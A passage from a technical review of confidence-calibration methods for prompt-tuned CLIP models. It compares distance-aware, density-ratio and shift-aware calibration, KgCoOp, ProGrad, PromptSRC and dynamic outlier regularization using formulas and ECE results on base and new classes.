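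The average change in ECE on new classes is small, but the changes on individual datasets are large and go in both directions. The temperature fitted on base classes cut CoOp's new-class ECE on DTD from 26.86% to 10.67%, but raised it on Flowers102 from 18.34% to 25.16%. It lowered ECE on four datasets and raised it on seven.

For the other six prompt-learning methods in the study, the base-fitted temperature raised the average calibration error on new classes. The error rose most for ProGrad and KgCoOp, which both use the original CLIP to guide training. Their tuned models are well calibrated on new classes but underconfident on base classes, so the fitted temperature is below 1 and raises confidence on both. With KgCoOp, this lowered ECE on base classes from 5.83% to 2.80% but raised it on new classes from 4.36% to 8.49%. With ProGrad, ECE fell from 5.76% to about 2.5% on base classes and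 rose from 4.22% to 10.25% on new classes.

Wang and colleagues also tuned CLIP on ImageNet, where they had 25,000 calibration images. They used ProDA (Prompt Distribution Learning), which learns a distribution over prompts instead of a single one. Temperature scaling then lowered ECE on base classes from 4.82% to 1.94% but raised it on new classes from 1.59% to 3.90%, so small calibration sets cannot fully explain why it worsens calibration on new classes.

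They could not apply binning methods, another family of corrections, to new classes. Histogram binning sorts predictions into confidence bins and replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its bin. In the usual multiclass version, each class has its own bins, so a class without labelled images has no measured accuracies to use. Tu and colleagues point out that vector scaling, which also has separate parameters for each class, has the same problem. Sharing one set of bins across all classes would avoid it, but those bins would contain accuracies measured on base classes, which for CoOp would make the confidence on new classes far too high.

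### Distance-aware calibration

Wang and colleagues found on StanfordCars and several other datasets that a tuned model tends to be more overconfident on new classes whose text embeddings lie further from those of the base classes. Their method, distance-aware calibration (DAC), uses this pattern and the class names to correct the model's confidence on new classes without any images of them.

For each new class *k*, DAC finds the *K* base classes with the nearest text embeddings and takes the average distance to them, $d_k$. Wang and colleagues use *K* = 5. They turn this distance into a score called proximity, which is 1 at distance zero and falls as the distance grows:

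$$P_k = e^{-d_k}$$

They compute proximity twice, with the text embeddings of the original CLIP and with those of the tuned model. If $d'_k$ is the average distance after tuning, the ratio of the tuned proximity to the original one is

$$\gamma_k = \frac{P'_k}{P_k} = e^{-(d'_k - d_k)}$$

The factor therefore depends only on how much tuning has changed the distance. A class far from the base classes gets no correction if it was equally far before tuning. The factor is below 1 for a class that tuning has pushed away and above 1 for one it has pulled closer.

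For a test image, the tuned model first makes its prediction $\hat{k}$. DAC then multiplies the logit scale by the factor of the predicted class:

$$z_j^{\text{DAC}} = \gamma_{\hat{k}} \cdot s \cdot \cos(v, t'_j)$$

DAC multiplies all of an image's logits by the same factor, so the prediction and the accuracy do not change. In effect, each predicted class gets its own temperature, $1/\gamma_{\hat{k}}$.

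Suppose tuning increases the average distance from 0.6 to 0.9. For vectors of length one, this corresponds to a fall in cosine similarity from 0.82 to about 0.60. The factor is $e^{-0.3}$, or 0.74, which lowers the logit scale from 100 to 74. In the running example, the tuned logits 30, 28 and 24 have gaps of 2 and 6 below the top one, and these shrink to 1.48 and 4.44. Confidence becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.48} + e^{-4.44}} \approx 0.81$$

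instead of 0.88. To halve the logit scale, tuning would have to increase the distance by 0.69.

If the model predicts a base class, DAC sets the factor to 1. Without this rule, DAC would tend to lower confidence on base classes as well, because CoOp also spreads their embeddings apart.

The next table gives average ECE in percent on the new classes of the 11 datasets.

| Method | No correction | Temperature fitted on base classes | DAC |
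|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 13.84 | 12.95 | 7.00 |
| CoCoOp | 6.29 | 9.18 | 4.82 |
| MaPLe | 5.77 | 6.68 | 4.61 |
| KgCoOp | 4.36 | 8.49 | 4.32 |
| ProDA | 4.27 | 7.70 | 3.99 |
| ProGrad | 4.22 | 10.25 | 3.74 |
| PromptSRC | 3.84 | 6.77 | 3.63 |

Without using any images, DAC halves CoOp's ECE and does slightly better than a temperature fitted on labelled images of the new classes (7.56%). It lowered CoOp's ECE on all 11 datasets, with the largest drop on DTD, from 26.86% to 10.48%. On FGVCAircraft, ECE was still 17.38%, down from 28.44%. Changing the number of neighbours has little effect, and the gains for CoOp on Flowers102 were similar with two other image encoders.

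DAC has almost no effect on KgCoOp, which keeps its prompts close to the original, so the text embeddings hardly move and the factors stay near 1. ECE fell slightly on six datasets and rose slightly on five. The largest change was on FGVCAircraft, from 12.53% to 11.78%. DAC measures only how tuning has changed the text embeddings, so it cannot correct errors that the original CLIP already made. Even with DAC, CoOp's calibration error of 7.00% is higher than the uncorrected error of any other method in the table. Switching from CoOp to CoCoOp or MaPLe would improve calibration on new classes more than applying DAC to CoOp does, and it would also recover most of the lost accuracy.

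The link between DAC's distance and overconfidence is also looser than the formula suggests, so the case for DAC is empirical. If training moves all new-class embeddings away from the base classes by the same vector, every new-class similarity for an image changes by the same amount (apart from a small effect of rescaling the embeddings to length one). The softmax over the new names then gives the same confidence as before, but DAC lowers it. New classes could also spread apart from each other without moving away from the base classes, which could widen their logit gaps while DAC's factor stayed at 1. The derivation doesn't fix the strength of the correction either, since $e^{-2d}$ would be as reasonable a measure of proximity as $e^{-d}$.

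### What DAC needs to know, and how it fares elsewhere

DAC needs the list of base class names, the original CLIP with its hand-written prompt, and a way to tell whether a predicted name is a base class. Someone who downloads a tuned prompt without the list of classes it was tuned on cannot compute the factors. The base-to-new protocol always specifies which classes are base and which are new. When the model chooses from base and new names together, DAC does not correct its confidence on new-class images that it assigns to a base class, because DAC adjusts only predictions of new classes.

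A user who can make this distinction could more simply apply the base-fitted temperature only when the model predicts a base class. In the base-to-new protocol, this would give KgCoOp its corrected 2.80% on base classes and leave new classes at 4.36%, almost the same as with DAC.

Other teams' tests of DAC have been less favourable. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, reran it on five prompt methods and the same 11 datasets. Average ECE on new classes fell for MaPLe, from 7.80% to 5.91%, but rose for the other four. ProGrad's rose from 5.04% to 6.13%, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported a fall from 4.22% to 3.74%.

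For CoCoOp on ImageNet, the two teams started from almost the same uncorrected ECE, 1.65% and 1.62%. With DAC, Wang and colleagues got 1.61% and Lv and colleagues got 7.85%. DAC has no fitted parameters, so a gap this large suggests a difference in implementation. CoCoOp builds a new prompt for every image, so a class has no single tuned embedding, and the teams may have chosen different ones for DAC. That cannot explain their disagreement on ProGrad, which uses the same prompt for all images.

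Ahamed and colleagues found that DAC gave no average benefit for HiCroPL, a newer prompt-learning method. Its ECE on the new classes of ten datasets averaged 3.69% without DAC and 3.75% with it. The gain for CoOp remains large, but CoOp was far worse calibrated than any of the models in these later tests.

### Density-ratio calibration

DAC borrowed its notion of proximity from *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, in which Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) applied it to images. They measured how close a test image's features are to those of its ten nearest neighbours in a held-out set. Across 504 ImageNet classifiers, they compared accuracy on images from dense and sparse regions that had the same confidence. The difference was statistically significant for more than 80% of the models, with accuracy generally lower in sparse regions. Temperature scaling barely changed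 this.

ECE can miss such a problem because opposite errors at the same confidence cancel. In their example, half the images lie in dense regions and half in sparse ones. The model gives every image a confidence of 70% but is right on 90% of the images in dense regions and 50% of those in sparse regions, so its ECE is zero. Errors on base and new classes can cancel in the same way when a test pools them.

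Density-ratio calibration, their remedy for models with continuous confidence scores, estimates the probability that a prediction is correct from two numbers, its confidence $\hat{p}$ and the image's proximity $D$. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on the held-out images. Let $f_1$ be the density of pairs $(\hat{p}, D)$ among correct predictions, and $f_0$ the density among wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives

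$$P(\text{correct} \mid \hat{p}, D) = \frac{a\, f_1(\hat{p}, D)}{a\, f_1(\hat{p}, D) + (1-a)\, f_0(\hat{p}, D)}$$

Xiong and colleagues estimate both densities by placing a smooth bump on each held-out prediction and summing the bumps. If accuracy is 80% and a pair is twice as common among wrong predictions as among correct ones, the new confidence is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67.

All three ingredients require labelled images. If only base classes have labels, $a$ is the accuracy on base classes, which is much too high for CoOp's new classes. Like temperature scaling, the method therefore improves calibration on base classes but can worsen it on new ones. With ProDA on ImageNet, the method cut ECE from 4.82% to 0.73% on base classes but raised it from 1.59% to 3.86% on new classes.

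Density-ratio calibration combined with DAC gave one of the best results in the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues. For CoOp on ImageNet, ECE on new classes was 10.69% without correction, 5.67% with DAC, 8.08% with density-ratio calibration and 3.29% with both. DAC uses the distances between class names, while density-ratio calibration uses the distances between images. Applying both corrections increased inference time from 0.12 to 15.91 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for DAC alone.

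ImageNet is the most favourable case for this combination, because estimating densities requires many images. On average over the 11 datasets, density-ratio calibration alone raised CoOp's new-class error from 13.84% to 15.23%. On EuroSAT, which has 20 calibration images, it raised ProGrad's new-class ECE from 7.40% to 69.06%. The combined methods' good result on ImageNet is weak evidence of how they would perform on such small datasets.

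### Shift-aware calibration

In 2025, Lv and colleagues published contrast-aware calibration, a correction designed for both base and new classes, which they renamed shift-aware calibration in a 2026 revision. It runs the original CLIP alongside the tuned one and adjusts confidence for each image according to how much the two models' image-text similarities differ. It needs neither labelled images nor a list of base classes.

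The earlier name comes from a measure called contrast. It is the similarity between an image and its correct class name minus the highest similarity to any wrong name, averaged over images. For the tuned models KgCoOp and MaPLe, datasets with higher contrast tended to have lower ECE on new classes. But this difference is negative for every misclassified image, so part of this pattern is just that calibration is worse where accuracy is low. Calculating contrast also requires the correct labels.

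The correction itself uses a different quantity, which needs no labels. With $N$ candidate classes, let $c_i$ and $c'_i$ be the image's cosine similarity to class *i* in the original and the tuned model. The shift is their average absolute difference:

$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |c'_i - c_i|$$

An exponential function turns the shift into a factor for the logit scale:

$$\gamma = \alpha\, e^{-kz}, \qquad \alpha = 1.10,\; k = 15$$

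The constant *k* makes the factor sensitive to small changes in similarity, and $\alpha$ lets the factor exceed 1, so the method can also raise confidence. It raises confidence when the shift is below 0.0064 and lowers it when the shift is larger. A last step squares any factor below 0.9 or above 1.0 to strengthen the correction.

In the running example, tuning changed the similarities from 0.30, 0.29 and 0.27 to 0.30, 0.28 and 0.24. The absolute differences are 0, 0.01 and 0.03, which average to a shift of 0.0133, so the factor is $1.10 \times e^{-0.2}$, or just over 0.90. Confidence falls from 0.88 to about 0.85. If the shift were slightly larger, the factor would drop below 0.9 and the squaring step would reduce it to 0.81, lowering confidence to 0.83.

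If tuning raised every similarity by 0.02, the softmax probabilities would not change, but the method would still cut the confidence in the example from 0.88 to 0.78, because the shift would be 0.02 and the factor after squaring 0.66. The method also makes even its own reference model, the original CLIP, more confident, because the shift is then zero and the factor is 1.10 squared, or 1.21. This hardly affected zero-shot CLIP's average error on new classes (4.64% before, 4.51% after), but on ImageNet the error rose from 2.10% to 5.92%.

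The 2025 paper reports the following average ECE in percent over the 11 datasets.

| Method | Base, uncorrected | Base, corrected | New, uncorrected | New, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | 3.60 | 3.05 | 5.44 | 4.24 |
| KgCoOp | 5.87 | 4.10 | 3.98 | 3.85 |
| MaPLe | 2.80 | 2.50 | 7.80 | 5.35 |
| ProGrad | 5.93 | 4.17 | 5.04 | 4.04 |
| PromptSRC | 3.74 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 3.47 |

The averages improve for all five methods on both groups of classes, which no temperature fitted on base classes achieved for these methods. On base classes, however, Lv and colleagues compared their method only with binning methods. Ordinary temperature scaling did better in experiments by Wang and colleagues that started from nearly the same errors, reaching 2.80% for KgCoOp and about 2.5% for ProGrad. A user with labelled base-class images would still do better to fit a temperature for those classes.

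Lv and colleagues left CoOp out because of its low accuracy on new classes, but it would have been a harder test. CoOp changes the similarities of base-class images considerably, and its confidence on them is about right, so a rule that lowers confidence after a large shift could make it underconfident on base classes. The method also takes more computation than DAC when applied to MaPLe and PromptSRC. Because these two alter the image embeddings, each test image has to pass through the image encoder a second time to give the original similarities.

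The paper's averages for new classes do not clearly support its reason for using the original CLIP as a reference, which is that CLIP's predictions are more cautious than those of tuned models. Mean confidence on new classes was 76% for zero-shot CLIP and between 72% and 76% for the five tuned models. Accuracy was 74.35% for zero-shot CLIP and 70.13% for both MaPLe and ProGrad. Some of the confidence figures are wrong, because for a few datasets the gap between confidence and accuracy is larger than the ECE, which is impossible. Still, they suggest that MaPLe is overconfident on new classes mainly because it has lost accuracy, much like CoOp.

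The choice of the two constants is the main reason for caution about the new-class results. Lv and colleagues tried four values of *k* and four of $\alpha$, and compared them by average ECE on the new classes of the same 11 datasets used for the main results. For each constant, the chosen value was the best one for four of the five methods, all except KgCoOp. The reported improvements are therefore probably somewhat larger than a user would see on a new task.

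The constants also have to be fairly accurate. For ProGrad, the correction reduced the error on new classes from 5.04% to 4.04%. Raising *k* from 15 to 20 gave 8.20%, and lowering $\alpha$ from 1.10 to 1.05 gave 7.09%, both worse than no correction. Lv and colleagues name the manual tuning of these constants as a limitation. A user with a new task has no labelled images of the new classes to tune them on.

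## Pulling learned prompts back toward the original CLIP

CoOp loses accuracy on new classes, and post-hoc corrections cannot restore it. Several prompt-learning methods try to prevent this loss by keeping the learned prompt close to the original model. They bring accuracy and calibration on new classes back to roughly the zero-shot level, but tend to leave the model underconfident on base classes. A later method, dynamic outlier regularization, tries to avoid this underconfidence.

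### KgCoOp's penalty

The simplest of these methods is KgCoOp (Knowledge-guided Context Optimization). *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2023) compared CoOp's text embeddings with those from hand-written prompts on the 11 datasets. Accuracy on new classes fell more on datasets where training had moved the embeddings further. The embeddings moved most on DTD, where accuracy also fell most, by about a fifth of its zero-shot level.

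KgCoOp therefore adds the squared distance between the two sets of embeddings to CoOp's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert t'_k - t_k \rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $t_k$ is the original text embedding of base class $k$, $t'_k$ is the learned one, $N$ is the number of base classes, and the weight $\lambda$ is 8. The original embeddings never change, so KgCoOp computes them once and trains as fast as CoOp. The penalty covers only base classes, but it also helps new classes because the same context vectors precede their names.

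For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals two minus twice the cosine similarity, so a smaller penalty means a higher similarity. The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues reprints the formula with the similarity itself added to the loss. Minimizing that loss would push the embeddings away from the originals. The term must be a misprint for one minus the similarity, because in their experiments a larger $\lambda$ brings text divergence back toward the zero-shot level.

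On ImageNet, Yao and colleagues measured an average squared distance of 0.18 without the penalty and 0.006 with it, which correspond to cosine similarities of 0.91 and 0.997. With a weight of 8, a squared distance of 0.18 would add 1.44 to the loss, far more than the 0.22 saved in the running example by raising confidence from 0.71 to 0.88. Small movements can still reduce the total loss, and they can still affect predictions. With a logit scale of 100, moving an embedding by 0.077 (the square root of 0.006) can change a logit by up to 7.7, enough to reverse many predictions.

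In the original experiments, the penalty raised CoOp's accuracy on new classes from 67.99% to 73.60%, close to zero-shot CLIP's 74.22%. Accuracy on base classes fell from 82.63% to 80.73%, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### ProGrad and PromptSRC

ProGrad changes the gradient instead of the loss. At each step, Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*, compute two gradients for the context vectors. The first, $G_d$, comes from the cross-entropy loss on the labelled images. The second, $G_g$, comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original CLIP's probabilities and the tuned model's, a measure of how much they differ. If the angle between the gradients is at most 90 degrees, ProGrad uses $G_d$ as it is. Otherwise it removes the conflicting part:

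$$G = G_d - \lambda\,\frac{G_d \cdot G_g}{\lVert G_g \rVert^2}\,G_g$$

Suppose $G_g$ is (0, 1) and $G_d$ is (3, −1). With $\lambda = 1$, the result is (3, 0), so a small step still lowers the classification loss without moving the probabilities further from the original CLIP's. For 16 images per class, Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.8, which leaves a fifth of the conflicting part.

PromptSRC (Prompting with Self-regulating Constraints) trains prompts in both encoders, so it has to limit changes to the image embeddings as well. In *Self-regulating Prompts*, Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023) add separate penalties to the loss for changes in the image embeddings, the text embeddings and the output probabilities. They also average the reference text embeddings over several templates and the learned prompts over training epochs. They thought these measures necessary because, in their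 tests, longer training with the ordinary loss alone raised accuracy on base classes but lowered it on new ones. This result supports the suspicion that CoOp's 200 passes over the training images contribute to its problems, although the model they tested, unlike CoOp, had prompts in both encoders.

### Underconfidence on base classes

The next table shows how the three methods did in the 2026 measurements by Sharifdeen and colleagues. The averages cover the ten datasets other than ImageNet.

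| Method | Base accuracy (%) | Base ECE (%) | New accuracy (%) | New ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.2 | 3.8 | 74.9 | 4.7 |
| KgCoOp | 81.7 | 6.4 | 74.1 | 3.9 |
| ProGrad | 76.6 | 5.2 | 74.0 | 4.5 |
| PromptSRC | 84.7 | 4.3 | 75.8 | 4.6 |

On new classes, all three are about as accurate and as well calibrated as zero-shot CLIP. On base classes, they are more accurate than zero-shot CLIP but have a higher ECE.

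Wang and colleagues (2025) added the KgCoOp penalty to CoOp and measured ECE on both base and new classes. ECE fell from 14.49% to 4.48% on new classes but rose from 3.07% to 5.82% on base classes. For MaPLe, the penalty lowered ECE from 5.46% to 4.29% on new classes and raised it from 2.75% to 4.01% on base classes. They explain that the penalty keeps confidence at the zero-shot level while training still improves accuracy on base classes, so confidence ends up below accuracy.

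Results on individual datasets mostly fit this account. Sharifdeen and colleagues found that KgCoOp hardly changed base-class accuracy on Food101, and ECE stayed below 2%. On Flowers102, accuracy rose from 71.80% to 95.16% and ECE rose from 3.11% to 12.12%.

But confidence also rises. The accuracy and ECE figures in the 2025 paper imply that mean confidence on the base classes of the 11 datasets was at most 73.1% for zero-shot CLIP and at least 76.5% for KgCoOp, a rise of at least 3.4 points, while accuracy rose by 12.8 points. The same calculation gives a rise in confidence of at least 7.5 points for PromptSRC. PromptSRC is both more accurate and better calibrated than KgCoOp on these classes, so staying close to the original CLIP does not have to cause severe underconfidence.

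The size of the trade-off also depends on how poorly calibrated CoOp is on base classes. Sharifdeen and colleagues measured an average base-class ECE of 6.35% for CoOp and 6.02% for KgCoOp over all 11 datasets, which suggests no trade-off. But CoOp's average is high mostly because of FGVCAircraft, where its ECE was 25.70%, against 5.84% in the 2025 paper. The trade-off reappears without that dataset, with CoOp averaging 4.4% and KgCoOp 6.3%.

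### Dynamic outlier regularization

KgCoOp restricts the embeddings of base classes, although overconfidence is mainly a problem on new classes. Wang and colleagues' dynamic outlier regularization (DOR) instead restricts the embeddings of ordinary nouns other than the base class names. These nouns substitute for the new class names, which are unknown during training.

DOR takes its nouns from WordNet, an English lexical database with more than 150,000 words, and removes the names of the base classes. It puts each remaining noun in a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" and embeds the prompt with the original CLIP. It then ranks the nouns by their average cosine similarity to the base classes and keeps the top 5,000. For FGVCAircraft, whose base classes include the A380 and the Boeing 717, the selected nouns include "airliner" and "jetliner". For the actions in UCF101, they include "weightlifting"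 but also "near thing" and "going", so the ranking sometimes selects poor matches.

At each training step, DOR draws a random batch of $B$ nouns from this set, by default as many as there are images in the batch. It embeds each noun twice, once with the learned context vectors and once with the hand-written prompt. The penalty is one minus the average similarity between the two versions:

$$L_{\text{DOR}} = 1 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos(t'_b, t_b)$$

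Training minimizes $L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda L_{\text{DOR}}$, with $\lambda = 8$ for CoOp and 2 for other methods. If a batch contained two nouns with similarities of 0.98 and 0.90, the penalty would be 0.06 and would add 0.48 to CoOp's loss. Training would move the nouns that far only if doing so reduced cross-entropy by more than 0.48.

The penalty does not apply to the base classes directly, but it still constrains their embeddings because they share the context vectors with the nouns. Training has to find context vectors that change the embeddings of "A380" and "Boeing 717" while hardly changing that of "airliner". This seems possible, since on FGVCAircraft the logits for base classes resembled CoOp's and those for new classes resembled zero-shot CLIP's.

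Wang and colleagues also tested the idea by gradually replacing the base class names in KgCoOp's penalty with outside nouns. As the share of outside nouns grew, calibration improved on base classes but hardly changed on new ones. This is good evidence that penalizing the base classes themselves causes much of KgCoOp's underconfidence.

Their other argument, based on the angle between the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss, is weaker. The two gradients mostly pointed in opposing directions for KgCoOp, CoPrompt and PromptSRC, and were nearly at right angles for DOR. But any penalty that limits training must oppose the classification loss at some point, because the two gradients cancel exactly at a minimum of the combined loss.

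### What DOR improves

The following results from the 2025 paper are percentages averaged over the 11 datasets, without and with DOR. CoPrompt penalizes inconsistency with the original CLIP, and PromptKD trains prompts to reproduce a teacher model's outputs.

| Method | Base ECE | New ECE | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 3.07 → 2.67 | 14.58 → 6.49 | 61.74 → 72.01 |
| DePT | 6.04 → 7.67 | 14.58 → 7.50 | 65.04 → 71.39 |
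| CoCoOp | 3.60 → 4.22 | 6.14 → 4.02 | 72.47 → 74.59 |
| MaPLe | 2.75 → 2.83 | 5.46 → 4.44 | 73.89 → 75.89 |
| CoPrompt | 2.56 → 2.96 | 5.96 → 4.69 | 73.29 → 74.50 |
| KgCoOp | 5.82 → 6.07 | 4.48 → 3.99 | 72.21 → 73.14 |
| PromptKD | 4.73 → 4.81 | 4.38 → 3.66 | 79.80 → 80.81 |

CoOp improved the most. Its new-class ECE fell on ten of the 11 datasets, for example from 15.98% to 2.31% on SUN397, and rose only on OxfordPets, from 1.57% to 2.94%. On FGVCAircraft, CoOp improved but remained badly calibrated, with an ECE of 21.21%. Its average ECE on base classes also fell, but the results varied by dataset, with ECE falling on five and rising on six.

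ECE on base classes rose for every other method in the table, by a small amount for most but by 0.6 points for CoCoOp and 1.6 for DePT. Their base-class accuracy changed by less than a point, so the extra error probably comes from changed confidence. Only the CoOp results support Wang and colleagues' claim that DOR breaks the trade-off between base and new classes. For the other methods, DOR gives a better balance than the KgCoOp penalty. In a direct comparison on MaPLe, ECE on new classes was nearly the same with DOR (4.26%) as with the KgCoOp penalty (4.29%), but ECE on base classes was 3.06% with DOR and 4.01% with the penalty.

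DOR helps less when a method already stays close to the original CLIP. It lowered new-class ECE from 4.15% to 3.80% for PromptSRC and from 4.07% to 3.80% for TCP, another regularized method. Differences this small are uncertain, because the paper gives different averages for MaPLe with DOR in different places (4.26%, 4.44% and 4.71%).

### How much of the gain is recovered accuracy?

For most methods in the table, new-class ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose, or by less. CoCoOp's accuracy rose by 2.12 points and its ECE fell by the same amount. CoOp's accuracy rose by 10.3 points and its ECE fell by 8.1, so the additional correct predictions could explain the whole drop in ECE even if average confidence had not fallen.

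Distance-aware calibration reduced CoOp's new-class ECE to 7.00% in the 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues, almost as low as DOR's 6.49%. But it doesn't change CoOp's predictions, while DOR makes the model about ten percentage points more accurate.

KgCoOp and CoOp with DOR have almost the same accuracy on new classes, 72.21% and 72.01%, but their ECEs are 4.48% and 6.49%, so accuracy cannot explain the difference in calibration. A likely reason is that KgCoOp keeps confidence lower, which helps calibration on new classes and hurts it on base ones.

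On the pathology images of pathMNIST, recovered accuracy explains much less of the improvement in calibration. DOR cut CoOp's new-class ECE from 61.28% to 14.99% but raised accuracy by only four points, to 35.68%. Most of the improvement must come from lower confidence, because mean confidence was at most 50.7% with DOR, compared with an estimated value of roughly 93% for CoOp. DOR recovered only part of the accuracy lost with CoOp, leaving it nine points below zero-shot CLIP's.

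A user who knows which class names are new can more simply go back to the hand-written prompt for those names. In the base-to-new protocol, this gives zero-shot CLIP's accuracy and ECE on new classes, both better than those of CoOp with DOR, and leaves CoOp's results on base classes unchanged. When the model must choose among base and new classes together, however, scores from the two prompts may not be comparable, and a single prompt that works for both groups would be more useful.

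A temperature fitted on ImageNet is another option for new classes. Wang and colleagues found that it gave a lower new-class ECE than DOR for KgCoOp (3.36%), MaPLe (4.05%) and PromptSRC (3.48%), but a higher one for CoOp (7.96%). It worsened base-class calibration for all five methods tested, so it would have to be used only on new classes.

### Does the choice of nouns matter?

Wang and colleagues compared several sets of words for CoOp. The figures are average ECE in percent.

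| Words in the penalty | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CoOp) | 3.07 | 14.58 |
| Nouns near the base classes | 2.68 | 7.09 |
| Random nouns | 2.80 | 7.33 |
| Nouns far from the base classes | 2.95 | 7.72 |
| The true new class names | 3.13 | 4.34 |

Almost any nouns work, since near nouns beat random ones by only 0.24 points. That gap is smaller than the 0.6-point difference between the 7.09% here and the 6.49% the paper reports for the same method elsewhere. Training on near nouns probably keeps the text encoder's output stable for words in general, not just for those that resemble the new classes.

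Using the true new names works much better, with an ECE slightly below zero-shot CLIP's 4.61%. Most users don't have these names during training, but anyone who does should include them. DOR's main results do not depend on the noun list containing some of the new names. When Wang and colleagues removed all of them from the list, CoOp's ECE on new classes rose only from 6.49% to 6.77%.

Changing the nouns more frequently helps a little. New-class ECE was 6.49% with a fresh batch at every step and 7.43% with a fresh batch every 1,000 steps. Even a pool of ten nouns considerably improved calibration on new classes, although it worsened calibration on base classes.

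Ranking the nouns by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity lowered CoOp's new-class ECE from 6.49% to 4.74%, which is hard to explain. The two measures give the same ranking for embeddings of length one, so they should select nearly the same nouns. Unless the embeddings had different lengths, much of this gap may be due to chance, and the smaller differences between noun lists would then be even less meaningful.

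### Shifted images and other forms of training

DOR also helps when the classes stay the same but the images change. For CoOp trained on ImageNet, DOR lowered average ECE on the four ImageNet variants from 7.18% to 4.89%, close to zero-shot CLIP's 4.79%, and raised average accuracy from 57.72% to 59.73%. On ImageNet-A, ECE fell by 4.3 points but accuracy rose by only 2.3, so lower confidence probably contributed too. ECE there was still 11.07%, compared with 8.34% for zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet-R, where CoOp was already well calibrated, ECE rose from 0.80% to 1.58%.

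DOR lowered MaPLe's average ECE on the variants from 5.23% to 4.58% with almost no change in accuracy. On ImageNet itself, DOR slightly raised ECE for both methods, to about 1.6% for CoOp and 1.5% for MaPLe.

The same idea works for methods that change the image embeddings. Wang and colleagues replaced the nouns with images from half of the ImageNet classes, chosen to differ from the training classes, and tested two methods on four datasets. Average ECE on new classes fell from 6.99% to 5.58% for visual prompt tuning, which adds trainable vectors to the image encoder's input, and from 6.71% to 5.14% for CLIP-Adapter. Average ECE on base classes barely changed for either method, though it rose from 6.09% to 7.13% for CLIP-Adapter on StanfordCars.

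DOR had less effect on CaRot, a full fine-tuning method that already includes measures to improve calibration. Average ECE fell from 7.28% to 6.73% on base classes and from 4.92% to 4.77% on new ones. Later prompt-learning methods also keep embeddings near the original CLIP's, but add terms that control how far apart the classes are. To keep the embeddings near CLIP's, Sharifdeen and colleagues match their overall mean and spread to the originals, while Ahamed and colleagues limit the angle by which each one moves.

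## Regularizing margins and angles between class embeddings

KgCoOp's penalty improves calibration on new classes but leaves the model underconfident on base classes. Two training methods from 2026 each add two terms to the training loss. One term pushes classes apart to raise confidence on base classes, and the other keeps the text embeddings near the originals to limit overconfidence on new classes.

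### The margin and moment-matching losses

Sharifdeen and colleagues start from the logit margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. In the running example, with logits of 30, 29 and 27, the margin is 1 if the first class is correct and −1 if the second is. For a batch of images with margins $m_1, \dots, m_B$ and average margin $\bar{m}$, they add this loss to cross-entropy:

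$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha\,\bar{m} + \beta\,\text{Var}(m_1, \dots, m_B), \qquad \alpha = 0.1,\; \beta = 0.01$$

The mean term raises the average margin, while the variance term discourages much larger margins for a few images. The variance term is weak at these settings. The derivative of the loss with respect to one margin is proportional to $-\alpha + 2\beta(m_i - \bar{m})$, so minimizing the loss raises a margin unless it already exceeds the batch average by about 5 logits.

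Cross-entropy also raises margins, but its gradient with respect to the margin shrinks as the model becomes confident. With two classes, the size of this gradient is one minus the probability of the correct class, so it falls below the margin loss's constant 0.1 once that probability exceeds 90%. The margin loss therefore matters most for images that the model already classifies confidently.

The margin loss can worsen calibration on new classes because they share context vectors with the training classes. Suppose a new-class image has logits of 30, 28 and 24, and the second class is correct. If training has produced context vectors that widen all gaps by half, the top class's leads of 2 and 6 become 3 and 9, and confidence in the wrong answer rises from 0.88 to 0.95. Sharifdeen and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss widening the gap in favour of a wrong top class. This can happen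 on new classes, which have no labels to steer the change, but not directly in training, where the loss uses the correct label and so pushes the wrong class down.

Their moment-matching loss is meant to prevent this. It compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the original text embeddings with those of the tuned ones, $\mu'$ and $\Sigma'$:

$$L_{\text{mom}} = \lVert \mu' - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \Sigma' - \Sigma \rVert_F^2$$

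The second norm is the sum of the squared differences between matrix entries. For vectors of length one, the squared length of the mean equals the average cosine similarity over all pairs, so preserving the mean also preserves the average separation between classes. Individual classes can still move, because if two classes swapped embeddings, the loss would stay at zero, but KgCoOp's penalty would rise.

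### M-PFT's two losses

Ahamed and colleagues work with angles instead of logits. In M-PFT, the separation loss takes each base class's cosine similarity to its closest neighbour and averages these values over the $N$ base classes:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{k \neq j}\, \cos(t'_j, t'_k)$$

If classes A and B have a similarity of 0.9, B and C 0.8, and A and C 0.7, the closest-neighbour values for A, B and C are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the loss is 0.87. Lowering the similarity between A and C would not reduce the loss, because neither is the other's closest neighbour.

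The anchoring loss is the average squared angle, in radians, between each tuned embedding and its original:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \theta_j^2$$

This is almost the same as KgCoOp's penalty, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is close to $\theta^2$ for small angles. The main difference is the weight, which is 1.4 in M-PFT and 8 in KgCoOp. M-PFT applied to CoOp therefore amounts to KgCoOp with a weaker penalty and an added separation term with weight 0.4.

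### Results on base and new classes

Ahamed and colleagues compare the two methods on the ten datasets other than ImageNet. All figures are percentages for CLIP ViT-B/16. Their results for the unregularized methods and for the margin and moment losses largely repeat those of Sharifdeen and colleagues, so they are not independent measurements.

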